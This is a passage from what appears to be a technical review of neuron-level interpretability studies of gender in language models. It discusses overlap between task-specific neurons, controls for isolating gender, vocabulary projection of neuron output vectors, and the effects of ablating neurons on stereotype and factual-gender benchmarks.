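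However, at least two of the ten have a much broader role: L2N7003 and L2N4090, the general neurons that the model also needs for arithmetic. When Yu and Ananiadou set these two to zero, accuracy on a reading comprehension test also fell, from 63.5% to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

An arithmetic example shows how two neurons in layer 2 can have such a large effect. The model normally continues "3+5=" with "8", but with the two neurons removed, it answers "1". One reason is that the activation of a neuron in layer 19, whose output vector raises the scores of "eight" and "8", falls from 3.79 to 0.48. The activations of two other neurons that matter for this sum change sign, so these neurons now lower the scores of the words they used to raise. Removing a neuron in layer 4 that Yu and Ananiadou had found with the nurse prompt changes the activations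 of those two neurons by only 0.8% on average, and the model still answers "8".

General neurons rank high for gender because the model needs them to predict all kinds of words, including "woman" and "8". Averaging over more gender prompts removes neurons that matter only for particular words, such as "nurse" or "pink", but not the general neurons, which matter in every prompt.

GKnow's lists may not contain these neurons. If Veloso and Schütze score only the last position, a neuron active mainly at the opening marker won't rank high. But other general neurons may be active at the last position, and the overlap counts would include them.

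### Overlap without gender

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how many units unrelated tasks share. They ranked attention units and feed-forward neurons for seven tasks: three sets of legal questions, mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. Their score is similar to the one used for GKnow but takes the gradient only once, at the actual activation. They selected the top 0.5% of units for each task.

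In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 units selected for each task were on all seven lists. In Olmo 3, a later model than the one in GKnow, 1,078 of 5,488 were. With random selection, we would expect none. So in Llama, more than a third of the important units for translation are also important for law, medicine and mathematics, and none of these tasks is about gender. But in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, no unit was on all seven lists.

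When Onami and colleagues set the neurons selected for one task to zero, accuracy on that task usually fell close to zero, and in Llama accuracy on other tasks often did too. After they removed the neurons shared across tasks, suppressing the rest harmed only the task those neurons were selected for. This suggests that researchers could find gender neurons by also ranking neurons for unrelated tasks and dropping from the gender list any that are selected for those tasks.

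But when they suppressed the whole mathematics list in Llama, which by definition contains all 2,055 shared units, accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. The shared units therefore appear unnecessary for the other tasks, even though they rank among the most important units for each. Yu and Ananiadou's two neurons passed a stricter test, because removing just those two harmed other tasks.

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each of seven kinds of bias: gender, age, disability, nationality, religion, social class and sexual orientation. The gender set shares an average of 34.5% of its neurons with each of the other six sets in Llama 3.1, 36.5% in Gemma 3 and 44.4% in Olmo 3. Two random sets of 500 neurons in Llama would share about 0.1%.

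Gamboa and colleagues conclude that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent bias in general. The lists of neurons could also overlap because the prompts for all seven kinds of bias have the same format. Each prompt includes an instruction to fill in a blank and answer with one word, so neurons that help the model follow this instruction could be on every list. Gender bias and religious bias would then share neurons even if the model represents them separately.

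These figures are higher than the 10% overlap in GKnow between Llama tasks that predict different kinds of words. The comparison is rough because the scores, list lengths and model versions differ. Still, it suggests that prompt format and the kind of answer may affect overlap more than whether both tasks are about gender.

### Controls that would isolate gender

The most useful control would be a set of prompts that match GKnow's in everything but gender. For the pronoun tasks, for example, researchers could rank neurons for these prompts:

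| Prompt | Expected word | About a person | Gendered pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister is nice, isn't | she | yes | yes |
| The nurse is nice, isn't | she | yes | yes |
| The table is nice, isn't | it | no | no |
| The neighbours are nice, aren't | they | yes | no |

Neurons that rank high for all four prompts probably help write pronouns or complete tag questions. Those that rank high for "sister" and "nurse" but not for "table" or "neighbours" are better candidates for gender neurons. The other tasks need their own controls. "Mary's gender is? Answer:" could be paired with "Mary's nationality is? Answer:", and "Her name is" with "Her surname is". The surname prompt would be useful because L24N12384, one of the name neurons in Llama, also affects surnames such as "Smith".

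Matched prompts can't rule out every other explanation. "She" and "he" are the only common English pronouns for one person apart from "they", which these models rarely predict as a singular pronoun. A neuron for singular pronouns that refer to people would therefore rank high for "sister" and "nurse" and low for both controls, even if it raised "she" and "he" equally.

Researchers could exclude such neurons by combining the matched prompts with a contrastive score for "she" against "he". This would be easy with GKnow because Veloso and Schütze already added the opposite word to the prompts for pronouns and gender words.

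In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used several controls of this kind in a study of grammar. They compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the two. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, like those of Vig and colleagues, so their overlap figures are not comparable with GKnow's.

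They first tested the method's consistency by dividing the sentences for each phenomenon into two halves and selecting units from each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The same check would show how reliable GKnow's lists are. If the selections from two halves of the prompts for one noun task in Llama shared only 20 neurons, an overlap of 15 between different noun tasks would be close to the maximum we could expect, but if they shared 90, that overlap would show that the tasks depend on different neurons.

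They then used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The units selected from two halves of this data overlapped by 1.03%, so the method does not simply select the same highly active units every time. Integrated gradients might do worse on a test like this, because they don't compare two versions of a sentence.

Reflexive pronouns must agree with the noun in gender ("Mary saw herself", not "himself") and in number ("the girls saw themselves", not "herself"). In the same study, the units for these two kinds of agreement overlap by 23.1%, and agreement phenomena as a group share more units with each other than with other parts of grammar. A unit that matters for choosing "herself" over "himself" may therefore be involved in agreement generally rather than gender in particular.

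### Sharing across languages

The largest neuron-level study of gender across languages, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), examines grammatical gender in three multilingual models, one version of BERT and two of XLM-R. The researchers trained a classifier to predict grammatical features from the models' last layer, and selected the 50 coordinates most informative about each feature in each language. They used different words for training and testing so that the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the gender of individual nouns.

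For gender, they compared 378 pairs of languages. The overlap was significantly above chance in 15% of pairs in BERT, 32% in the smaller XLM-R and 19% in the larger one. Grammatical number was shared more widely, with significant overlap in 40%, 51% and 74% of pairs in the same three models. Chance overlap is much higher here than in GKnow because each layer of BERT has only 768 coordinates. Two random sets of 50 would share about three, which would be a surprising overlap between two random lists in Llama.

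Stańczak and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to reuse neurons because they have less capacity, which would explain why the larger XLM-R shares fewer for gender. But their results are limited evidence about how models handle "she" and "he" in English. Grammatical gender applies to objects too (a table is masculine in German), and a neuron that carries information about gender isn't necessarily one that the model uses to make predictions.

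Gamboa and colleagues measured feed-forward neurons in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, but they combined all kinds of bias. Two languages share between 6.6% and 30.6% of their 500 bias neurons, less than different kinds of bias usually share. The highest overlap is between English and Chinese in Llama, while pairs with Filipino consistently have low overlap. Gamboa and colleagues attribute this low overlap to the small amount of Filipino in the training data. However, the Filipino prompts cover only gender and sexual orientation, while the other prompts cover more kinds of bias, which could also lower the overlap.

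Partial sharing would fit with *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022), a study of directions in a model's internal vectors rather than single neurons. Gonen and colleagues found that some gender components are common to several languages and others are specific to one. A classifier trained to recognise gender in one language worked well in others, but a method trained to remove gender in one language did not transfer easily. So finding the same gender neuron in English and German would not be enough to predict the effect of removing it in both.

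## Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

The rankings in GKnow show that a neuron matters for a gender task, but not which words it makes more or less likely. Vocabulary projection gives a first indication of those words. Without running any prompts, researchers multiply the neuron's output vector by the model's unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

### From an output vector to a list of tokens

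For a neuron with output vector v, the score of token t is

z_t = e_t · v

where e_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The neuron's direct contribution to the token is its activation a times this score, apart from the final rescaling, so a negative activation favours the tokens at the bottom of the list.

If a neuron's score is +0.8 for "she" and −0.7 for "he", its direct effect on log( p(she) / p(he) ) is a × (0.8 + 0.7), or 1.5a, where a is the neuron's activation. An activation of 1.5 raises the log-odds by 2.25, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 9.5. An activation of −0.5 lowers the log-odds by 0.75, which roughly halves those odds.

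The idea goes back to a 2020 blog post on the "logit lens" by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream between layers and treated the result as the model's provisional prediction of the next word. Yu and Ananiadou credit two 2022 papers, one by Geva and colleagues and one by Dar and colleagues, with extending the idea from the residual stream to single neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues summarise the Geva paper as describing an output vector as an update that promotes a small set of related tokens.

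A list of top tokens doesn't show how large their scores are. Even a random vector has ten highest-scoring tokens. If the scores for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens followed a normal distribution, about ten of them would be more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A list is informative when its tokens have something in common, and usually a person or another language model judges whether they do.

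### Four neurons with clear token lists

Yu and Ananiadou name four gender neurons in Llama-7B. Three are feed-forward neurons, and the fourth, in layer 18, belongs to an attention head. The table shows some of each neuron's highest and lowest tokens, and its activations in "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a".

| Neuron | Highest tokens | Lowest tokens | "nurse" | "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
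| Layer 11, no. 17 | herself, woman, actress, lady | himself, male, gentlemen, boy | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, no. 6938 | himself, male, his, boy | herself, woman, lady, actress | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, head 7, no. 56 | himself, gentleman, male, Mr | herself, actress, femme, girl | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, no. 3114 | herself, mother, woman, daughter | himself, son, male, father | 1.09 | −0.03 |

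In the nurse sentence, the two neurons with feminine words at the top have positive activations and the two with masculine words at the top have negative ones, so all four favour feminine words. In the guard sentence, all four signs are reversed, so the neurons favour masculine words.

The size of the effect is less consistent. If the neuron in layer 20 had the scores from the example above, its activation of 1.09 would multiply the odds of "she" over "he" by about five, while an activation of −0.03 would reduce those odds by only 4%. To calculate the real effects, we would need the neuron's scores for "woman" and "man".

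These lists are also clearer than we should expect for important neurons in general, because Yu and Ananiadou chose these neurons partly by their projections. They separated the neurons with gendered tokens from the general neurons, which also rank high but have projections that are hard to interpret. A neuron can therefore be among the most important for gendered predictions without having a gendered word in its list.

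### The ten shared neurons in GKnow

A neuron counts as interpretable if its ten highest or ten lowest tokens include a gendered term, meaning one of the pronouns, names or gendered nouns in GKnow. All ten shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze list meet this criterion. The table shows up to five of the published tokens from each end, leaving out some repeats, and adds a description of the contrast.

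| Neuron | Highest tokens | Lowest tokens | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo L29N6458 | her, she, hers, herself | he, his, His | feminine and masculine pronouns |
| Olmo L31N8077 | spokesman, ils, handsome, ico, Brothers | she, her, herself, woman | mostly masculine words and feminine words |
| Olmo L30N10936 | Rob, Tim, Mark, Core | Laura, Sarah, Rachel, Anna, Michelle | male and female names |
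| Olmo L28N8701 | they, he, she | his, don, did, everyone, our | subject pronouns and a mixture with possessives |
| Olmo L30N5440 | him, them, her | s, he, she | object and subject pronouns |
| Llama L28N2183 | him, HIM, ihn | he, He | object and subject pronouns |
| Llama L30N13342 | HIM, ihn, lád, him, ihm | he, He | object and subject pronouns |
| Llama L30N6390 | his, himself, zijn, jeho | he, He | possessive or reflexive and subject pronouns |
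| Llama L23N13431 | bey, Desc, Crom, Kop | Mark, Gene, Rob, Phil | word fragments and male names |
| Llama L24N12384 | Ell, Eld, zier, Al, Ker | John, Jones, Smith, Johns | word fragments and common English names |

Only the first three neurons separate feminine from masculine words, and all three are in Olmo. L29N6458 is closest to the example with "she" and "he", since it has feminine pronouns at one end and masculine ones at the other. L30N10936 separates feminine from masculine names in the same way. L31N8077 is less symmetrical, since its lowest tokens are all feminine but its highest include "ico" as well as "spokesman" and "handsome".

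The two Llama name neurons are harder to interpret. L23N13431 has male names at one end, but its other end has fragments such as "Crom" and "Kop" instead of female names. It could directly make male names more or less likely without having the opposite effect on female names. The label "male names" is too specific for L24N12384, because its tokens include the surnames "Jones" and "Smith". Of the tokens in the table, only "John" is on GKnow's list of gendered terms.

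### Gender or grammatical case

The five remaining neurons separate pronouns by case, the grammatical distinction between "he" for the subject of a verb, "him" for its object and "his" for possession. Olmo's L30N5440 shows this most clearly, with "him", "her" and "them" at one end and "he" and "she" at the other. Masculine and feminine pronouns appear together at both ends, so the neuron doesn't separate them by gender. L28N8701 groups "he", "she" and "they", so it doesn't separate singular from plural either.

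The Llama neurons make the same distinction in several languages. German "ihn" and "ihm" ("him" in two cases), Dutch "zijn" and Czech "jeho" (both "his") all appear at the opposite end from "he".

A neuron for grammatical case would rank high for every pronoun task in GKnow, just as a general pronoun neuron would. The prompts end in phrases like "laughed because", "wished that" and "isn't", after which only a subject pronoun fits. A neuron that makes subject pronouns more likely therefore helps with both masculine and feminine prompts.

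The tasks that share each neuron also fit this. The five case neurons are the ones shared by all four pronoun tasks and no other tasks. The two neurons that also matter for another kind of prediction, L29N6458 and L31N8077, both separate feminine from masculine words. With only ten examples, this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if much of the overlap between pronoun tasks came from grammar.

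However, the three Llama neurons could still affect gender, because all their recognisable pronouns are masculine. Their lists of the ten lowest tokens include several spellings of "he" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, so "she" could be just off the list or far from it. The next table compares three hypothetical neurons to show why this matters.

| Hypothetical neuron | she | he | her | him | "she" minus "he" | "her" minus "him" |
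|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Case | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Case, masculine pronouns only | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The case neuron has no direct effect on the choice between "she" and "he". The third neuron does, but the direction depends on the sentence. When its activation is positive, it favours "she" over "he" where the sentence needs a subject and "him" over "her" where it needs an object. Calling it feminine or masculine would therefore be misleading, even though it would change the balance between "she" and "he" in a test that used only subject pronouns.

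Researchers could tell these neurons apart by publishing the scores of all four pronouns. They could also add prompts that need an object, such as "The sister is here, and I like", and compare activations. A gender neuron should change sign between "sister" and "brother", while a case neuron should change sign between the two kinds of prompt. Possessives are less useful here because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his".

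### How easily a neuron passes

Veloso and Schütze's criterion requires a single gendered term at either end, so a case neuron passes as easily as a gender neuron. Some random neurons will also pass. GKnow has about 130 gendered terms. Each could correspond to up to about four tokens, since, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out, common words often have separate tokens with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. That makes at most about 520 tokens. If we draw 20 tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000, the chance that at least one is on the list is

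1 − (1 − 520/128,000)²⁰ ≈ 8%

For Olmo, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, it is about 19%.

These are probably overestimates. Terms such as "mother-in-law" aren't single tokens, and related tokens tend to appear together, so fewer neurons would have at least one listed term. But a neuron that has nothing to do with people could still pass, because some terms have other meanings. "Count" is listed as a title of nobility but is also common in computer code, and "Mark" is a verb as well as a name.

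Veloso and Schütze don't report two figures that would make the criterion much more informative. The first is the share of all shared neurons that pass. If most pass, the ten examples may be typical, and shared neurons usually act directly on gendered words or pronouns. If few pass, most of the overlap between tasks comes from neurons with no visible connection to gender. At least 56 of Olmo's neurons are on all four pronoun lists, and at a pass rate of 19% we would expect about ten of them to pass by chance.

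The second is the pass rate for random neurons, preferably from the same layers, because token lists tend to be clearer near the output. If 60% of shared neurons passed and 5% of random ones did, passing would be good evidence that a neuron is related to gendered vocabulary. If the rates were similar, passing would not be evidence of this. A stricter criterion would require feminine terms at one end and masculine terms at the other. Judging by the published tokens, L29N6458 and L30N10936 would pass easily, L31N8077 would probably pass because of "spokesman" and "Brothers", and the others would fail.

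Gurnee and colleagues avoid word lists by looking at the distribution of scores over the whole vocabulary. They use its kurtosis,

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. This is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to the mean. They distinguish three kinds of neuron in GPT-2. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and raise a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons also have high kurtosis but lower a small set, such as tokens with an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide much of the vocabulary into two groups, for example tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

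Some of the sets they found are grammatical, such as second-person pronouns, so neurons for pronoun case in Llama and Olmo are not surprising. High kurtosis shows that a neuron acts on a few tokens, but not whether those tokens have gender in common, so L30N5440 could score as high as L29N6458.

Gerstner and Schütze applied these categories to a version of Olmo 7B and found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons, together less than 1% of the model's 352,256 neurons. That share depends on the cutoffs. They set the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance and required a very high kurtosis for the other two groups, so many neurons with fairly clear token lists may fall outside all three.

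Avrahamy and colleagues offer some evidence that kurtosis is a useful measure. They compared neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 95% of the random neurons in Olmo 7B and 90% of them in Llama 2 7B. A similar comparison for gender neurons would show whether their token lists are unusually sharp for their layer.

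### Effects missing from the token list

Before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Llama also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Veloso and Schütze, like Yu and Ananiadou, skip this step and apply the unembedding matrix directly to the output vector, but Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) normalise the vector first in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

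The learned weights can change the order of the tokens. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 1), the row for "she" is (1, 0) and the row for "he" is (0, 0.9). Without the weights, "she" scores 1 and "he" scores 0.9. With weights of 0.5 and 1, "she" scores 0.5 and "he" still scores 0.9, which puts "he" first. Olmo doesn't have this problem because, as Gerstner and Schütze note, its normalisation has no learned weights. In Llama, the effect on the neurons in the table is probably modest, since a list with "him", "HIM" and "ihn" at one end and several forms of "he" at the other is too orderly to be an accident.

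Because normalisation divides the final vector by its size, a neuron can change the model's predictions through an output vector that has almost no direct effect on any token's score. Suppose the final vector favours "she" over "he" by 2 in log-odds, which makes "she" 7.4 times as likely. A neuron then adds a long vector that is nearly at right angles to every row of the unembedding matrix and doubles the length of the final vector. Normalisation now divides by twice as much, so the difference falls to 1 and "she" is only 2.7 times as likely as "he". The projection of this neuron would show scores close to zero for both words.

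Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights were the 15th largest in the model, yet its scores varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at high values, the model's predictions became more evenly spread over many words, while the rank of the correct word changed little. They call it an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron in the previous layer with an almost opposite output vector, which made the predictions more concentrated. The mechanism may be more complicated, because a higher activation of the first neuron sometimes made the predictions more concentrated too.

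Projection also misses effects that pass through later attention layers. Attention heads in GPT-2 often attend only to the marker that opens the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector the marker contributes is about 19 times smaller than those from other tokens, so attending to it effectively turns the head off. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 4 that turns off a head in layer 5 this way. When they removed the neuron's contribution to that head, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. If a neuron turned off a head that carries information from "nurse" to the end of the sentence, the neuron could make "she" much less likely even if its projection contained no gendered tokens.

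Strong examples of entropy neurons and of neurons that turn off attention heads appear to be rare. With the cutoffs that Gerstner and Schütze chose, Olmo has 2 of the first kind and 21 of the second. But every neuron before the last layer can affect later layers to some extent, and integrated gradients include these indirect effects. A neuron can therefore rank among the top 100 for a gender task because of an effect that projection onto the vocabulary cannot show.

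Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test an alternative that includes indirect effects. They fix a unit's activation at a high value, run the model on 32 short random texts, and record which tokens' scores change most on average. This takes only a little more computation than projection. The two methods often led to similar descriptions, but the comparison used features from sparse autoencoders, so this result may not hold for neurons. For gender neurons, it would make sense to replace the random texts with gender prompts, because a neuron that affects how an attention head processes "nurse" will do little in a text without such a word.

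### What activates the neuron

Two neurons with similar token lists can function differently, because the list doesn't show when each neuron is active. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with six neurons in the last layers of Olmo that each act on a small set of tokens. One promotes "review" when the model is already close to predicting "review", for example after the description of a book. Another promotes "these" when the model is predicting words like "today" or "nowadays" but not yet "these", which makes sense because "these days" is a common phrase.

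One method compares each neuron's input vectors with its output vector. Enrichment neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while depletion neurons reduce the direction they detect. With gendered words, an enrichment neuron could respond to an emerging prediction of "she" by making "she" more likely, and a depletion neuron could respond to the same prediction by making it less likely, even if both have "she" at the same end of their token lists. Across 12 models, enrichment is more common in the early and middle layers, and the last layers tend more towards depletion. Calculating these similarities takes less than a minute per model, so it would be easy to do for the neurons in GKnow.

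A neuron's effect on a token also depends on the sign of its activation. One of the six Olmo neurons has "when" among its lowest tokens, so positive activations suppress "when" and negative ones promote it. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest negative activation was −6.14 and its strongest positive one was 2.67, so it promotes "when" at its strongest. The "review" neuron has stronger positive activations, with a maximum of 13.75 and a minimum of −2.25.

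Veloso and Schütze describe L31N8077 as suppressing feminine pronouns and the word "woman", which is true only when its activation is positive. Half of their prompts are feminine, and the neuron can directly raise "she" in these prompts only if its activation is negative. Similarly, all five Llama neurons in the table have "he" or male names at the low end, and can directly promote these words only when their activations are negative. The published lists don't include activations, so we can't tell whether the sign changes between feminine and masculine prompts.

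Even neurons that do suppress words are easy to misread. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons in GPT-2 are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens is therefore most active where a year is likely. They suggest that the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons to make its predictions better calibrated. Similarly, a neuron that lowers the probability of "she" might be most active in sentences about women, so it could be a mistake to infer from its token list that it responds to men.

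Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much these two sides of a neuron differ. They had a language model write one description of each neuron from the texts that activate it most and another from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection. For each description, a second model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For 2,560 feed-forward neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on activating texts passed 85.6% of the time and those based on projection 71.2%. A random description would pass about half the time, so projection contains some information about what activates a neuron, but considerably less than the activating texts do.

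The second test checked the descriptions against the model's output. The researchers amplified a unit while the model continued prompts such as "I think", did the same for two random units, and asked another model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Projection generally did better than activating texts on this test. But the scores for units in feed-forward layers reached only 45% to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, so a clear token list doesn't guarantee a visible effect on what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes a single unit's effect on the text hard to see.

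The two kinds of description often complement each other. In a manual comparison of 100 sparse autoencoder features, the two descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For most of the rest, one description added to the other or was more general. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For a gender neuron, the activating texts could show whether it responds to women, to pronouns in general or to the end of a tag question, which can't be determined just from finding "she" in its token list.

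### Early layers and mixed neurons

Token lists are less reliable for neurons further from the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on projection captured a unit's effect less well in early layers and gradually better in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become common only after about the middle of GPT-2 medium, and that suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points, and largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

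One reason is that layers may represent the same information in different ways, but the unembedding matrix only fits the last layer's output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) calls these differences a "representational dialect". The paper studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to the residual stream. To check ordinary projection, it uses a version of the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer. The correction can only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it is less likely to produce the answer by learning the task itself. Researchers could apply a similar correction to gender neurons in early layers before concluding that the neurons' output vectors are unrelated to gender.

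For neurons in the first few layers, the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, can be more useful than the unembedding matrix. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of Olmo that activates on "Thailand". Its output vector is close to the embeddings of "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". They call most of these additional examples quick analyses, but the approach would suit the neurons that You and colleagues found in the first layers of Llama and Qwen. The embedding matrix isn't always necessary in the first half of a model. Yu and Ananiadou's neurons in layers 11 and 14 of Llama-7B have token lists as clear as that of the neuron in layer 20.

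One output vector can also combine several groups of tokens, and only the strongest will reach the top ten. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate these groups with a method called ROTATE. It searches for a direction that is close to the neuron's vector but has token scores with higher kurtosis, hides the tokens that stand out, and repeats the search up to 50 times. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

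One experiment tested the output vectors of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The model put each vector into words, then did so again after one channel was removed. Tokens from the removed channel became 87% to 90% less common on average. When a different channel was removed from the same neuron, those tokens became slightly more common, though the results varied widely between neurons. The groups of tokens in one output vector can therefore be largely separate, and a neuron with "she" in its top ten tokens may also promote words unrelated to gender.

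Avrahamy and colleagues also tested a simpler method on Gemma, which takes the top tokens of the original vector as one group, then hides them and takes the next ones. Using these groups to predict what activates a neuron worked no better than chance. ROTATE's channels were correct in about 46% of cases in the same model, compared with a chance level of 17% to 24%. This suggests that reading further down a token list is a poor way to find a neuron's other functions. It doesn't show that the top tokens of an output vector are uninformative about the neuron's output, because the test used the gate vector.

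L24N12384 would be a good neuron to try the method on, because "John" and "Smith" appear at the same end of its list. If male first names and surnames were separate channels, the neuron might have a distinct effect on male names. If they shared a channel, it would be more accurate to call it a neuron for common English names.

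## What happens when gender neurons are removed

Removing a neuron shows how much a model's predictions depend on it, while a vocabulary projection suggests which words it affects. To remove, or ablate, a neuron, researchers replace its activation with zero or with its average activation and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They often do this to reduce gender bias. Veloso and Schütze removed neurons that matter for stereotypical predictions, such as "female" for a nurse, and checked whether the models still predicted factual gender correctly.

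### How GKnow tests removal

Veloso and Schütze removed neurons by setting their activations to zero. They selected the 10 and the 50 highest-scoring neurons from a single task, in which the model predicts a gender word after a stereotypical term. One prompt is "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", with "Female" as the expected word. They chose this task because someone who wants to reduce bias would look for neurons there, and because two of their test sets mostly need nouns or adjectives, not pronouns.

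Each GKnow test prompt has three possible answers: the expected word, the word for the opposite gender, and a neutral word ("they" for pronouns, "person" for gender words). The three published probabilities always add up to 100, so they must be shares of the three words' combined probability, and they don't show how likely the words are compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

The test sets are small, with probably 80 stereotypical prompts and 182 factual ones, because the proportion of prompts in which a given word ranks first is always a multiple of 1/80 for the stereotypical set and 1/182 for the factual set. These sizes fit the eight tasks in which the model predicts pronouns or gender words, two with stereotypical subjects and six with factual ones.

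Veloso and Schütze used two other benchmarks to check whether the effects carry over to different sentences. In *StereoSet* (2020), each sentence has a gap and three possible completions, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated to the context. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) contains sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, which annotators labelled gender-specific if they contain a clue to the missing word's gender and neutral otherwise. A good model should strongly prefer one gender in the gender-specific sentences and neither in the neutral ones. Llama and Olmo can only predict the next word, so Veloso and Schütze used only sentences with the gap at the end. That left 104 from StereoSet, and 63 neutral and 49 gender-specific ones from DiFair.

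### Results on stereotypical and factual prompts

The table shows each word's share of the probability, in percent.

| Model and prompts | Word | None removed | 10 removed | 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | expected | 67.66 | 63.59 | 47.03 |
| | opposite | 28.90 | 26.38 | 23.81 |
| | neutral | 3.43 | 10.03 | 29.16 |
| Llama, factual | expected | 91.49 | 90.12 | 79.86 |
| | opposite | 7.17 | 7.92 | 12.38 |
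| | neutral | 1.33 | 1.96 | 7.77 |
| Olmo, stereotypical | expected | 63.66 | 56.29 | 56.26 |
| | opposite | 26.62 | 29.15 | 31.11 |
| | neutral | 9.72 | 14.55 | 12.63 |
| Olmo, factual | expected | 90.07 | 85.52 | 82.80 |
| | opposite | 7.95 | 11.37 | 13.49 |
| | neutral | 1.98 | 3.12 | 3.71 |

Removing neurons selected for stereotypes also harms factual predictions. Before removal, Llama ranked the expected word highest in all 182 factual prompts. With 50 neurons removed, it ranked the opposite gender highest in 10 of them and the neutral word highest in 9. Some of the neurons that contribute to predicting "female" for a nurse must therefore also affect predictions for words such as "sister", as we would expect from the overlap between the two lists.

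On stereotypical prompts, removing the neurons from Llama lowers the expected word's probability by about 21 points and the opposite-gender word's by 5, and the neutral word gains all of it. The balance between the two genders hardly changes, with the expected word going from 2.3 to 2.0 times as probable as the opposite one. On factual prompts, the same ratio roughly halves, from 12.8 to 6.5. Olmo shows a similar difference, with the ratio falling from 2.4 to 1.8 on stereotypical prompts and from 11.3 to 6.1 on factual ones. By this measure, the removal weakened factual gender associations more than the stereotypes it was meant to reduce. However, these are ratios of averages, and when the expected word has over 90% of the probability, a small change in the opposite word's probability changes the ratio a lot.

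The neutral share can rise even if the model is no more likely to use neutral words. Suppose "female" has a probability of 0.20, "male" 0.08 and "person" 0.01, which gives shares of 69%, 28% and 3%. If removing the neurons cuts the first two probabilities to a tenth of their original values and leaves "person" at 0.01, with the lost probability going to other words in the vocabulary, the shares become 53%, 21% and 26%. These shares are close to Llama's results.

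Neurons that help the model produce gender words of either kind would have this effect, like the pronoun neuron in the earlier example.

The part-of-speech counts for Olmo support the same conclusion. After the removal of five neurons, verbs replaced many personal pronouns and adverbs rose from 44 to 80, but possessive pronouns stayed at 27. "His" and "her" are as gendered as "he" and "she", so the five neurons seem to help the model produce personal pronouns in particular. Base-form verbs rarely fit after "laughed because", which suggests that the removal damaged the model's grammar as well as its knowledge of gender.

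The figures combine pronoun and gender-word prompts, which may hide a difference between them. In Llama, the list of top neurons for gender words after stereotypical terms shares only 9 to 12 of its 100 neurons with each of the pronoun lists. The removal may therefore have harmed mostly the gender-word prompts, and the 24 stereotypical prompts in which Llama now prefers the neutral word may mostly be ones where that word is "person". Judging by the task sizes, about 60% of the factual prompts and half of the stereotypical ones call for a pronoun. That difference alone could make the factual prompts look less affected. Separate results for pronouns and gender words would show whether neurons shared within one kind of prediction also matter for the other.

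In Olmo, removing 50 neurons reduces stereotypes no more than removing 10, as measured by the expected word's share. That share stays at about 56% on stereotypical prompts but falls by a further 2.7 points on factual ones.

### Results on StereoSet and DiFair

StereoSet scores change little. With 50 neurons removed, the share of the stereotypical completion falls from 65.26% to 62.60% in Llama, which is not statistically significant, and from 65.55% to 61.42% in Olmo, which is. Testing only on StereoSet would show a slight improvement and miss the damage to factual gender.

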